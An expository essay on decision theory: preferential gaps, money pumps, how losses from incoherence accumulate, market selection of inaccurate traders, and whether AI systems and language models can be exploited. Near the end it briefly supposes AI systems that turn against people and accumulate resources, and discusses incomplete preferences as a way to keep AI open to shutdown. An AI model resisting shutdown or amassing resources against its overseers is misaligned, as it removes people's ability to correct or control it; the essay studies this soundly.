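Another kind of violation involves options that an agent cannot compare. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain after one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pile gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if offered an extra dollar with the egg.

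An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that such an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, proves that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility to avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

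There is a money-pump argument against preferential gaps. Suppose the agent owns the egg. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept the album in exchange. It also doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so it may then pay a dollar to get the egg back. It has lost a dollar and could do the same again. The wider the gap, the more an exploiter can charge. If a $10,000 difference would not settle the agent's choice between the two, it might pay $10,000 each time.

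The academic strictly prefers every trade the dean offers. An agent with a preferential gap merely has no objection to the trades, so it can refuse one without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, after giving up the egg, the agent would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album, so it would lose nothing.

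Thornley proves that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Y and Z would both be worse than X, and an agent that saw this coming would have taken X.

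An agent that meets these conditions loses nothing to its preferential gaps, whether it owns $10,000 or $10 billion. The rule doesn't help the academic, who has no preferential gap between any two of the three contracts. But the result also matters for axioms other than completeness, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### What the rule demands

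To follow the rule, an agent has to remember the options it has turned down, though not always all of them. If it turned down both the egg and the egg minus a dollar, it needs to remember only the egg, because anything worse than the egg minus a dollar is also worse than the egg. But it has to remember every rejected option that it cannot compare with the others. In a large organisation, everyone who trades on its behalf needs the same list. Otherwise an exploiter can take the egg from one department and sell it back to another. The rule therefore gets harder to follow as the agent's reach grows, even though it protects agents of any wealth.

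The rule is also harder to apply when the results of several decisions add up. Suppose a museum values paintings and manuscripts but has no view about how many paintings a manuscript is worth. This year it can buy two paintings or one manuscript, and it buys the manuscript. Next year it can buy one painting or two manuscripts, and it buys the painting. It ends up with one of each, whereas the opposite choices would have given it two of each.

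Neither purchase was worse than the alternative the museum turned down that year. To avoid the loss, the museum has to apply the rule to its total purchases over both years and know about next year's offer when it makes this year's choice. With 20 such choices, it has more than a million combinations to compare.

If the museum valued a manuscript at any fixed number of paintings, it would not end up with fewer of both than it could have had. For example, if it valued them equally, it would buy two paintings this year and two manuscripts next year, without needing to foresee the second offer. So an agent that can't foresee its options may lose something through incomplete preferences that it would have kept with complete ones. Thornley would blame such a loss on the agent's lack of knowledge, not on its preferences. That is a reasonable answer to whether the museum is irrational, but the museum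 still has one painting and one manuscript fewer than it could have had.

An agent following the rule may also end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Once the museum has bought one manuscript instead of two paintings, the rule requires it to buy two manuscripts next year instead of one painting, since the painting would leave it with the worse total. Anyone watching would conclude that it values a manuscript at two paintings or more, and further choices would narrow the range. The preferential gap still exists, because the museum could have started with the paintings, but it affects the museum's choices less and less. This could be a problem for proposals to keep AI systems open to shutdown by giving them incomplete preferences.

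How far this holds depends on the decisions the agent faces. Someone who chooses once between an egg and an album never has to settle on an exchange rate between them, but an agent that makes millions of related choices needs something close to one, or has to keep detailed track of its past choices, to avoid dominated outcomes.

### Consistent beliefs and accurate beliefs

Beliefs can also be consistent but useless. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is coherent but 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, with a 1% chance that it does. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is much closer to the truth. Researchers have estimated that delays to HIV treatment under a South African government with beliefs like the first person's led to about 330,000 deaths.

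Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested whether consistent people tend to have more accurate beliefs. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, 123 of them economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

To measure consistency, the interviewer said that among men in their 50s without symptoms, about 5% test positive and about 2.5% have the disease. Each man then estimated the chance that someone with a positive test has cancer, and the chance that someone with cancer tests positive. Under the laws of probability, the ratio between the two answers has to match the ratio between the two figures:

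$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{cancer})}=\frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{positive})}=\frac{2.5\%}{5\%}=\frac{1}{2}$$

Answers of 30% and 60% pass this consistency test, and so do 1% and 2%, so a man could be fully consistent without knowing anything about the PSA test. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with different questions. They asked for the chance that an American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime and the chance that he will die of it, and compared the answers with published estimates of 17.7% and 2.8%.

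Among the 125 men in the comparison, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, indistinguishable from zero. The 24 men who were perfectly consistent were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the others by a factor of about 2.5. The two least accurate men were both perfectly consistent. Inconsistency didn't predict who had taken the PSA test either. Men who said a doctor had influenced them were about 27 percentage points more likely to have taken it than otherwise similar men.

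The study is good evidence against a strong link between consistency and accuracy, at least for this group and these questions. With this sample, Berg and colleagues had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third, but they could easily have missed a weak one. Their result is compatible with true correlations from about −0.22 to 0.13. They also measured consistency with a single pair of answers. That measure partly tests arithmetic, while the accuracy questions tested knowledge of medical statistics. Economists may differ too little in their arithmetic for it to matter much.

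The study also doesn't show whether the men's inconsistent beliefs left them worse off. Nobody offered them bets that would have exploited their answers, and Berg and colleagues had no data on whether taking or skipping the test turned out well for the men.

Consistency and accuracy can be uncorrelated even if inconsistency always worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day a 40% chance. The penalty for each number is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two penalties add up to 0.25 if it rains and 0.85 if it doesn't. Coherent forecasts of 65% and 35% would have reduced the total to 0.245 or 0.845, an improvement of 0.005 in either case.

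Under this scoring rule, an incoherent forecaster can always find a coherent forecast that scores better whatever happens. But the improvement here is tiny compared with the penalty for being wrong about how often it rains. If it rains on 70% of such days, the incoherent forecaster's average penalty is 0.43, while a coherent forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance has an average penalty of 1.14. Differences in knowledge between forecasters can therefore hide the effect of consistency, even though each inconsistent forecaster would do slightly better by correcting their numbers.

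In another study, inconsistent people did better. Arkes and colleagues report that Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems and used three measures of whether their preferences were consistent over time. To be consistent over time, someone who prefers $60 in five weeks to $50 in four weeks should not switch to the $50 once four weeks have passed. People who violated both time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than people who didn't. The difference remained after controlling for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

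This result shows that people can violate these rules without earning less in an experiment, but it doesn't show that the violations earned them the extra money. Someone who always takes $50 now over $60 next month is consistent and earns the minimum. Someone who waits for the $60 half the time, for no particular reason, is inconsistent and earns more, but would have earned more still by waiting every time. If the first person prefers to have the money now, they have lost nothing by their own standards, and earnings are the wrong measure of how well they chose.

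## How losses accumulate over many decisions

Many inconsistencies cause only a small loss each time. The consumer who wavers between 55/45 and 45/55 loses about half a percent of a month's budget. But an agent may repeat a mistake like this thousands of times, and the total loss then depends on how the separate losses combine.

### Losses that add and losses that multiply

Suppose an agent starts with wealth W and makes the same mistake n times. If each mistake costs a fixed sum c, the losses add. If each costs a share s of everything the agent owns, they multiply. The agent is left with

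$$W-nc\quad\text{(losses add)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad W(1-s)^n\quad\text{(losses multiply)}$$

The academic's $60 a round is a loss of the additive kind. An investor who spreads a whole fortune badly across different assets every month has losses that multiply. (An agent that stakes only a tenth of its wealth each time loses only a tenth of that share.)

Wealth gives much less protection when each mistake takes a share of it. The table shows how many mistakes it takes to reduce a fortune to $100 if the agent earns nothing in the meantime.

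| Loss per mistake | Starting with $10,000 | Starting with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 165 | 167 million |
| 1% of wealth | 458 | 1,833 |

If each mistake takes 1% of an agent's remaining wealth, every 229 mistakes remove about nine tenths of it. An agent that starts with 100 times the minimum it needs to keep operating reaches that minimum after about 458 mistakes. An agent that starts with a million times more wealth reaches the same minimum after about 1,833 mistakes, which is only four times as many.

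### Leakage against growth

Most rich agents also earn something on their wealth. If an agent's investments grow by 5% a year and it loses 1% of its wealth each year through incoherence, its wealth still grows by 3.95% a year. Starting with $1 million, it would have $6.9 million after 50 years, about 60% of the $11.5 million it would have had without the losses.

At this rate of growth, an agent gets richer as long as it loses less than about 4.8% of its wealth a year to incoherence. So incoherence need not ruin an agent, and one that only wants to persist can continue this way indefinitely.

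Keeping up with rivals is harder. If the agent has one rival that starts with the same wealth, earns the same 5% and loses nothing to incoherence, the agent's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 38% after 50 years and to 12% after 200. This decline matters a great deal if the agent has to outbid the rival for a fixed supply of land, but little if it only wants to pay its bills.

A fixed loss takes a smaller share of a richer agent's wealth. An agent that earns 5% a year and loses $60 a year gets richer if it starts with more than $1,200 and eventually goes broke if it starts with less. Over 50 years, the $60 losses and the returns that money would have earned total about $12,600, whatever the agent's wealth. That is 11% of what an agent starting with $10,000 could have had, but only about a ten-millionth for one starting with $10 billion.

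### A bettor with two estimates

In these examples the size of the leak was simply an assumption. A betting problem shows how an inconsistency in beliefs can produce one.

A bettor repeatedly divides all its wealth between two outcomes, one with a 60% chance and the other with a 40% chance. A bookmaker pays back double the stake on the correct outcome. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), which applies betting theory to biology, uses a horse race to describe John Kelly's classic 1956 analysis of such bets. The same rule applies with two outcomes: in the long run, a bettor that splits its wealth in proportion to the true chances overtakes any bettor with a different strategy.

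A bettor that follows the rule puts 60% of its wealth on the event and 40% against it. Its wealth grows by a fifth when the event happens and shrinks by a fifth when it doesn't, for typical growth of about 2% per bet.

Now suppose an agent's estimate depends on how the question is worded. When asked how likely the event is to happen, it answers 55%. When asked how likely the event is not to happen, it answers 35%, which implies a 65% chance that it will. The two answers add up to 90% instead of 100%, so they break the laws of probability. The agent hears each wording half the time and bets according to its answer.

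The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much this costs. For a true chance p and an estimate b, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,b)=p\ln\frac{p}{b}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}$$

The divergence is zero if the estimate is correct and positive otherwise. When the event happens, the wealth of a bettor that staked a fraction p on it is multiplied by p/b relative to that of a bettor that staked b. When the event doesn't happen, the factor is (1 − p)/(1 − b). The divergence is the average logarithm of these factors, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, so it equals the second bettor's shortfall in growth per bet.

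When the true chance is 0.6, the divergence is 0.0051 for an estimate of 0.55 and 0.0054 for an estimate of 0.65, or about 0.0052 on average. Over 1,000 bets the shortfall adds up to 5.24. Since e<sup>−5.24</sup> is about 0.005, the agent typically ends with about 0.5% of what a bettor who always estimates 0.6 would have. Starting from $1, that bettor typically ends with about $556 million and the agent with about $2.9 million.

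The wavering agent got rich because the bookmaker's odds were even further from the truth than its own estimates. The bookmaker paid double on either outcome, which implies that the event is 50% likely. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of decisions, explains that a bettor's wealth grows when its model is closer to the truth than the odds are. If the odds had implied 58%, the same agent would typically have lost about 99% of its money over 1,000 bets. Its shortfall against the steady bettor would have been the same, because the odds affect both equally.

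Starting wealth doesn't change the shortfall either. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth equals the difference in their accumulated results plus a constant set by their starting ratio. A head start therefore only delays when the wavering agent falls behind. If it starts a million times richer than the steady bettor, it typically falls behind after about 2,600 bets, which takes less than two days at one bet a minute.

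These are typical results, and individual results vary widely with luck. After 1,000 bets, the wavering agent has about a 1 in 20 chance of being ahead of a steady bettor that started with the same amount. The two have the same average wealth over all possible runs of luck, because a few enormous winnings make up for the wavering agent's usual shortfall. An agent with γ at 0 cares only about that average, so wavering would be no loss by its own standards. But a coherent agent with γ at 0 would stake all its wealth on the more likely outcome every time instead of splitting it, and would have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

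The example also assumes that the agent can always stake its whole fortune. *KellyBench* notes that Bill Benter, who bet on a large scale, staked only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, to limit the harm from errors in his estimates. He also had to limit his bets because they moved the odds. A rich enough bettor can't keep staking the same share of its wealth, so its losses stop growing in proportion to its wealth.

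### Inconsistency and error

A bettor that always estimates 0.55 is coherent, but after 1,000 bets it typically holds about 0.6% of what the steady bettor at 0.6 holds, almost the same as the wavering agent. The shortfall depends on how far an agent's estimates are from the truth, and a coherent agent's estimates can be as far off as an incoherent agent's.

This kind of incoherence does guarantee some error, though. If the true chance were 0.55, the coherent bettor would lose nothing, while the wavering agent's shortfall would double to about 0.011 per bet. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of the wavering agent's estimates is wrong, and its average shortfall can't be lower than about 0.0052.

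The agent could avoid most of this by averaging its two estimates before it bets. It would then always bet as if the chance were 0.6, which is the true chance here. If the true chance were 0.55, averaging would still cut the shortfall from 0.011 to 0.005. Easley and colleagues note more generally that an investor whose bets vary randomly around some average does no better in the long run than one who always bets the average.

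### When random inconsistencies cancel

Random inconsistencies sometimes cancel out over many decisions, but not always. Suppose the wavering consumer splits spending between rice and beans 55/45 one month and 45/55 the next, and keeps alternating. Over a year, total spending on each food is exactly what it should have been. If the consumer can store both foods and eat equal amounts every month, the errors cancel. If the foods are fresh and have to be eaten within the month, the consumer loses half a percent every month, because a surplus of beans in March can't make up for a shortage in February.

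The difference is between an error, which can be positive or negative, and a loss, which in cases like this can't be negative. Suppose each decision has an error with average μ and standard deviation σ, and costs k times the square of the error, as it does near a smooth optimum. If the errors are independent, then over n decisions

$$\text{total error}\approx n\mu\pm\sigma\sqrt{n}\qquad\qquad\text{total loss}\approx nk(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

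If the mean error μ is zero, the average error shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions n grows, but the average loss stays at kσ². Random errors also add to the loss from a consistent bias.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) derives a formula of this kind for bets at even odds. If the true chance of winning is ½ + δ and the bettor misjudges δ by ξ, its growth rate is about 2(δ² − ξ²), as long as it still thinks the bet is worth taking. For the wavering agent, δ is 0.1 and ξ is 0.05 in either direction, which gives growth of about 1.5% per bet instead of 2%. Because ξ is squared, overestimates don't make up for underestimates.

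Because the shortfall grows with the square of the error, small errors reduce wealth slowly. If the agent's estimate swung only between 0.59 and 0.61, its shortfall per bet would be 25 times smaller, and it would typically hold 81% of the steady bettor's wealth after 1,000 bets but only 0.5% after 25,000. An agent that makes many more decisions therefore needs to be more consistent to keep the same share of a steady agent's wealth.

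Randomness can do more damage when it affects how an agent learns. Easley and colleagues study a learner that starts with two theories about the world, one of which is correct. At each step it gives slightly too much or slightly too little weight to the latest evidence, with equal probability. Its beliefs never settle because these errors multiply, and it loses out to any rival that does converge on the truth. For example, if the learner multiplies the weight of its past evidence by 1.1 at one step and by 0.9 at the next, the combined factor is 0.99. Over many such steps, the learner forgets most of what it has learned and overreacts to recent events.

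An inconsistency that shrinks over time is much less harmful. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives in their model only if its accumulated shortfall against every competitor stays below some fixed limit. If an agent loses 1% in the first year and the loss halves every year after that, the agent never falls below 98% of what it could have had. If the loss instead shrinks to a half of its original size in the second year, a third in the third year and so on, the total grows without limit and the fraction the agent keeps approaches zero, but losing even half would take far longer than the age of the universe.

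### Which traders markets eliminate

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition has this effect on firms. Those that behave as if they were maximising profits prosper and expand, and the others lose resources. Economists later asked whether markets also remove traders with inaccurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006) found in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that this depends on what traders can bet on.

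In a complete market, traders can bet on every possible outcome separately. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) gives an example with two outcomes, A and B. The price of a claim that pays $1 if A happens is the average of the traders' estimates of A's probability, weighted by their wealth. Whenever A happens, wealth moves towards those who thought it more likely. If one trader's estimate is closest to the truth, that trader eventually owns almost everything, and the price settles at their estimate.

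That price may be less accurate than the starting price. If two equally rich traders estimate 0.55 and 0.65 and the truth is 0.6, the price starts at 0.6. But the estimate of 0.55 has a slightly smaller divergence, so that trader eventually holds nearly all the wealth and the price moves to 0.55. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as a general feature of such models, because once the market selects the most accurate trader, opposite biases no longer balance out.

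Accuracy is not the only thing that counts. In a complete market where total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's long-run fate depends on a survival index,

$$\text{survival index}=\ln d-D$$

where D is the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth and d is the discount factor, which measures how much the trader values the next period relative to this one. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. In Blume and Easley's example, d is also the share of wealth that a trader reinvests each period. A trader who reinvests 96% and estimates 0.55 will therefore drive out one who reinvests 95% and estimates 0.6. Saving one percentage point more is enough to outweigh the inaccuracy.

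In an incomplete market, traders can't bet on everything, and an accurate trader may have no way to profit from another's mistake. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders buy the only available asset. One knows that it will double their money, while the other wrongly expects it to triple their money. The optimist therefore saves more. The two start with equal wealth, but ten periods later the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total. Blume and Easley acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that competition doesn't always favour accuracy.

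J. Bradford DeLong and three co-authors argued in 1991 that inaccurate traders survive as a group because a few of them get very lucky. Blume and Easley reply that, with a fixed number of traders, each inaccurate trader's share eventually goes to zero, so the group's share does too. In the betting example, if 100 wavering bettors each bet on different events, about five would be ahead of their steady counterparts after 1,000 bets. After 10,000 bets, each one's chance of being ahead would be less than one in a million.

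Almost all the traders in these models are coherent. They maximise expected utility but have wrong beliefs, so the models apply to incoherent agents mainly because inconsistent estimates can't all be accurate. Blume and Easley summarise one exception, a result by Scott Condie. Condie's traders consider a range of probabilities and judge every portfolio by the worst of them, which violates independence. They can survive alongside accurate expected-utility maximisers if the economy as a whole faces no risk, because they can hold riskless portfolios. If the economy does face risk, they vanish, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the range they consider.

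### How long elimination takes

These results describe what happens eventually, which may be too late to matter. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors with incorrect beliefs about how fast the economy grows. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive in the limit, but Yan found that with realistic numbers their elimination is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market. Curvature matters as well as patience, because in a growing economy investors with a high γ expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them, so they have less reason to save.

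Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found that investors who misjudge returns disappear much faster when they can choose among many assets. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, equivalent to losing about 11% a year. At 1% a year, the same loss would take about 300 years. Both papers rely on calibrated models, so neither shows how quickly real investors disappear. But the contrast between them suggests that an agent with more kinds of decisions to get wrong may fall behind much faster, even if each mistake looks small.

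How long an inaccurate investor can dominate a market also depends on its rival's accuracy. In the model that Easley and colleagues use, an investor with an error of size ε can expect to hold most of the market against a perfectly accurate rival for a time at most proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error quadruples this limit. If the rival is still learning, the limit rises to the order of 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on how fast the rival learns.

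People may also die before they profit from accurate beliefs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market where new people keep entering and nobody lives forever. Prices then depend on rich people who were right in the past, while people with more accurate beliefs about the present don't live long enough to benefit fully. An institution with no fixed lifespan could have longer to profit from accurate beliefs, but losses from its inaccurate ones would also have longer to accumulate.

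### Influence after the money has gone

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) presents a model in which traders with incorrect beliefs can significantly affect prices even when their wealth has become negligible. Traders who lose their money therefore don't necessarily stop affecting prices, contrary to what Friedman's argument suggests.

In a simple example from a 2004 draft by Kogan and colleagues, the economy's entire output is a dividend of between 0 and 1 on a single stock. When all traders are ordinary ones, with γ at 1, the stock costs half as much as a bond that always pays 1. Suppose a new trader, who wants to be paid mainly if the dividend is very low, buys claims to 99% of all output if the dividend is below 0.01 and to a small fixed amount otherwise. The chance of a dividend that low is only 1 in 10,000, and the claims cost only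 about 3% of the economy's wealth, yet the price of the stock falls by about half.

This happens because the other traders would have almost nothing left if the dividend were that low. They would pay a lot for a little more then, so even a small purchase by the newcomer raises the price of insurance against such a low dividend. The bond provides that insurance and the stock doesn't, so the stock becomes much cheaper relative to the bond.

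The size of the effect depends on whether output can fall close to zero and whether traders would pay almost anything to avoid having nothing. An agent that made mistaken bets on ordinary outcomes would need far more money to move prices this much. But where both conditions hold, an agent that has lost nearly all its resources can still have considerable reach, because its mistakes affect the prices everyone else pays.

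## Whether greater reach invites more exploitation

The wavering bettor fell behind its rivals even though no one set out to take its money. The academic lost money to a dean who understood the academic's preferences and designed trades around them. Exploiters like the dean have to choose their targets, and an agent that trades more is usually a more attractive target. But a large agent can also do more to protect itself, so it doesn't necessarily lose more.

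### When an exploiter enters

An exploiter has to find the inconsistency, and it has to hold something the agent wants. Both cost money, and much of this cost doesn't depend on how large the agent is. Let F be the fixed cost, T the volume the exploiter can trade with the agent, and q the share of that volume it can extract. The exploiter makes a profit if

$$q\times T>F$$

Suppose the fixed cost F is $50,000 and q is 0.5%. The exploiter then enters only if it can trade more than $10 million. It would take only $5,000 from an agent willing to trade $1 million, so it leaves that agent alone. It would take $5 million, a hundred times the fixed cost, from an agent willing to trade $1 billion.

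An agent loses nothing to exploiters until its trade passes a threshold, and above that its loss grows in proportion to its trade. No single exponent therefore relates loss to trade across the whole range. If trade grows from $5 million to $20 million, for example, the loss goes from nothing to $100,000.

Not all of this is an additional loss, since an exploiter may only collect what the agent would otherwise have wasted. Crossing the threshold matters most for agents that accept trades other people propose, because an exploiter can then create new trades, as the dean did.

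Being small doesn't protect agents from exploitation if they share the same inconsistency. If 1,000 shoppers each spend $20,000 a year and the same trick works on all of them, the exploiter can extract $100,000 from $20 million of trade. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes a test of such a trick, in which researchers ran 80 eBay auctions with different shipping charges. Auctions with free shipping brought in $7.54, while those with a $3.99 charge brought in $10.14 including shipping. Buyers paid about a third more because of how the seller split the price. Each lost only a few dollars, but a shop with thousands of customers could make a substantial income this way.

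### What happens when experimenters exploit people

If exploiters avoid small targets, we should find few ordinary people who have been repeatedly money-pumped. Arkes and colleagues looked for such people in the research literature. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and transitivity documented anyone being continually exploited through cyclic choices.

They also searched for research on preference reversals. A typical reversal involves two lotteries, A with a high chance of a small prize and B with a lower chance of a large one. Someone chooses A over B, but says they would sell A for $3 and B for no less than $5. An exploiter can sell this person B for $5, trade them A for B, and then buy A back for $3. The person ends up with no ticket and $2 less.

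The search produced 1,036 articles, of which only four tested whether people lost money through their reversals. In these four experiments, the researchers acted as the exploiter:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren started with a reversal rate of 33%. It fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage and to below 5% after nine.
- Chu and Chu counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three.
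- Cherry and Shogren found that reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%. It didn't make reversals less frequent, but they were already rare.

Most people stopped reversing their preferences soon after arbitrage began to cost them money. Without arbitrage, the results are less consistent. Cox and Grether found that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money.

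Arkes and colleagues found little evidence that incoherence is costly, but they warn that this doesn't show it costs nothing. Researchers may have thought the cost too obvious to test, or they may have found no cost and been unable to publish the result. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of costly incoherence. They received ten studies and thought only one deserved a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events together could be more likely than one of them alone.

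Their warning matters even more for large agents. Exploiting someone who takes part in an experiment for a few dollars is not worth a $50,000 investment, so under the entry condition we should expect a lack of money-pumped individuals. We could infer little from this about firms or states. The experimenters also repeated the same trick in quick succession, which made it easy to notice. An exploiter that wanted to keep its income could space out its trades and make each one look different.

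Learning quickly also protects an agent less when its trades are large. Suppose an agent always spots the trick after three trades and the exploiter takes 0.5% of each. The exploiter still makes a profit if each trade is worth more than about $3.3 million. If each trade is worth $1 billion, the agent loses $15 million before it learns.

### How large agents protect themselves

A large agent can refuse to deal with strangers, keep records that show when it has bought back something it recently sold, and pay people to look for such patterns. Suppose a team that stops all exploitation costs $500,000 a year. If q is 0.5%, the team is worth hiring if the agent would otherwise trade more than $100 million a year with exploiters.

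On these figures, agents with between $10 million and $100 million of such trade are in the worst position. They are large enough to attract exploiters but too small to justify hiring the team, and they lose between $50,000 and $500,000 a year. A larger agent pays $500,000 for the team however much it trades. In practice, defence probably gets more expensive as an agent grows, since a state with thousands of offices can't watch all of them with one team.

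Large agents can also retaliate. If an exploiter expects a 10% chance of a $10 million penalty, its expected costs rise by $1 million, and it needs $210 million of trade to break even instead of $10 million. The threat can deter an exploiter even if the agent would notice only after losing the money, as long as the agent could still find the exploiter.

An exploiter who holds little of what a much richer agent wants can still profit from it, because the exploiter can use the same goods many times. With three paintings worth about $1 million each, it could charge an agent with cyclic preferences among them $5,000 a swap and recover its $50,000 after ten swaps. Taking $10 billion would require two million swaps, so the exploiter's small holdings do limit how fast it can drain the agent.

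### How much immunity is worth

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be exploitable. He gives two main reasons to think that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems.

An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that would never happen. To exploit an agent's preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. If an AI system has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

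The second is that people rarely lose money to others because their preferences have the wrong structure. Fraudsters feed them false information, investors know more than they do, and employers or states have power over them. A perfectly coherent agent is vulnerable to all three. If an exploiter could take either $5 million through a money pump or $4 million through fraud, making the agent's preferences coherent would save it only $1 million.

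However, exploiters can't always switch methods so easily. The trades in a money pump are voluntary and may all be legal, whereas fraud can lead to prison. An exploiter willing to use a money pump might therefore leave a coherent agent alone. Bales accepts that immunity to money pumps has some value, but argues that it is likely to be worth less than what the agent must give up to achieve it.

Bales also points out that successful institutions can be exploitable. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they sit on a company board that decides by majority vote, the board has cyclic preferences even though each member could be consistent. Similarly, a democracy's preferences can cycle from one election to the next. Companies and democracies face strong competition but keep using these procedures, so Bales infers that exploitability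 does them little harm or that the procedures have benefits that outweigh the harm.

This is fairly weak evidence that the losses are small, and Bales doesn't consider it decisive. A board usually controls its own agenda, so an outsider can't make it vote on X, Y and Z in whatever order would profit the outsider most. And if all the companies in an industry decide by majority vote, none of them has a more coherent rival to lose to. The survival of these institutions shows that the losses aren't fatal, but the losses could still be large.

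Bales expects competitive pressure to make AI systems less exploitable, especially in situations they often encounter or where someone is likely to exploit them. This fits the entry condition, since an AI system that handles a lot of money has more reason to be consistent about how it trades that money than about choices nobody can profit from.

### Whether language models can become immune

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models will remain open to money pumps because of how they produce answers. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, then either takes the most probable one or draws one at random.

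Suppose a model's probabilities for its answers reflect four possible rankings of three options:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

When the model is asked to choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 60%, because A is above B in the first and third rankings. It also gives B a 60% probability against C, and C a 60% probability against A. A model that always gives the most probable answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. This is the same cycle as on the company board, with rankings in place of board members. A model that draws its answers at random can produce cycles even if it has only two rankings.

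Its stated probabilities can be inconsistent for the same reason. In another example, two events can't both happen. The model assigns a 40% chance to their probabilities being 30% and 40%, a 30% chance to their being 10% and 20%, and a 30% chance to their being 20% and 10%. Its most probable answers are 30% for the first event and 40% for the second, which add up to 70%. But its most probable answer for the chance that either happens is 30%, because the last two possibilities both give that total and together have a 60% chance.

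An exploiter can take advantage of this with bets that pay $100. It sells the model a bet on the first event for $30 and one on the second for $40, then buys from it a bet that pays if either happens for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40. If it starts with $1,000, it has nothing left after 25 rounds. Someone with the same uncertainty could avoid this by averaging the possibilities, which gives consistent probabilities of 21%, 25% and 46%.

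These examples assume that the exploiter asks each question in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to, so a capable model can make its later answers consistent with them. Goldstein accepts that this could remove the incoherence. The argument also assumes that a model's probabilities for related statements fit together and that the model remains uncertain about its answers. Goldstein defends both assumptions by pointing to how developers train these models.

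Even if the argument is right about language models, an AI system that uses one may be harder to exploit, because it could work out expected values before answering or check every trade against a shared record. It would then be like the organisation whose departments had to share a list of the options they had turned down.

A system without such a record becomes easier to exploit as its reach grows. A model that holds a million conversations at once gives an exploiter a million chances to use the same trick, which the exploiter has to discover only once. An exploiter with its own copy of the model can search for inconsistencies in private, which lowers F. Bales makes a similar point about an adversary that obtains an AI system's source code.

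Goldstein suggests that people could use this to take resources away from AI systems that have turned against them. Knowing about the trick wouldn't protect a system, because its answers would still follow from its word probabilities. But the trick would work only if the system didn't coordinate its trades across conversations, and a system that had accumulated large resources would probably have learned to coordinate them already.

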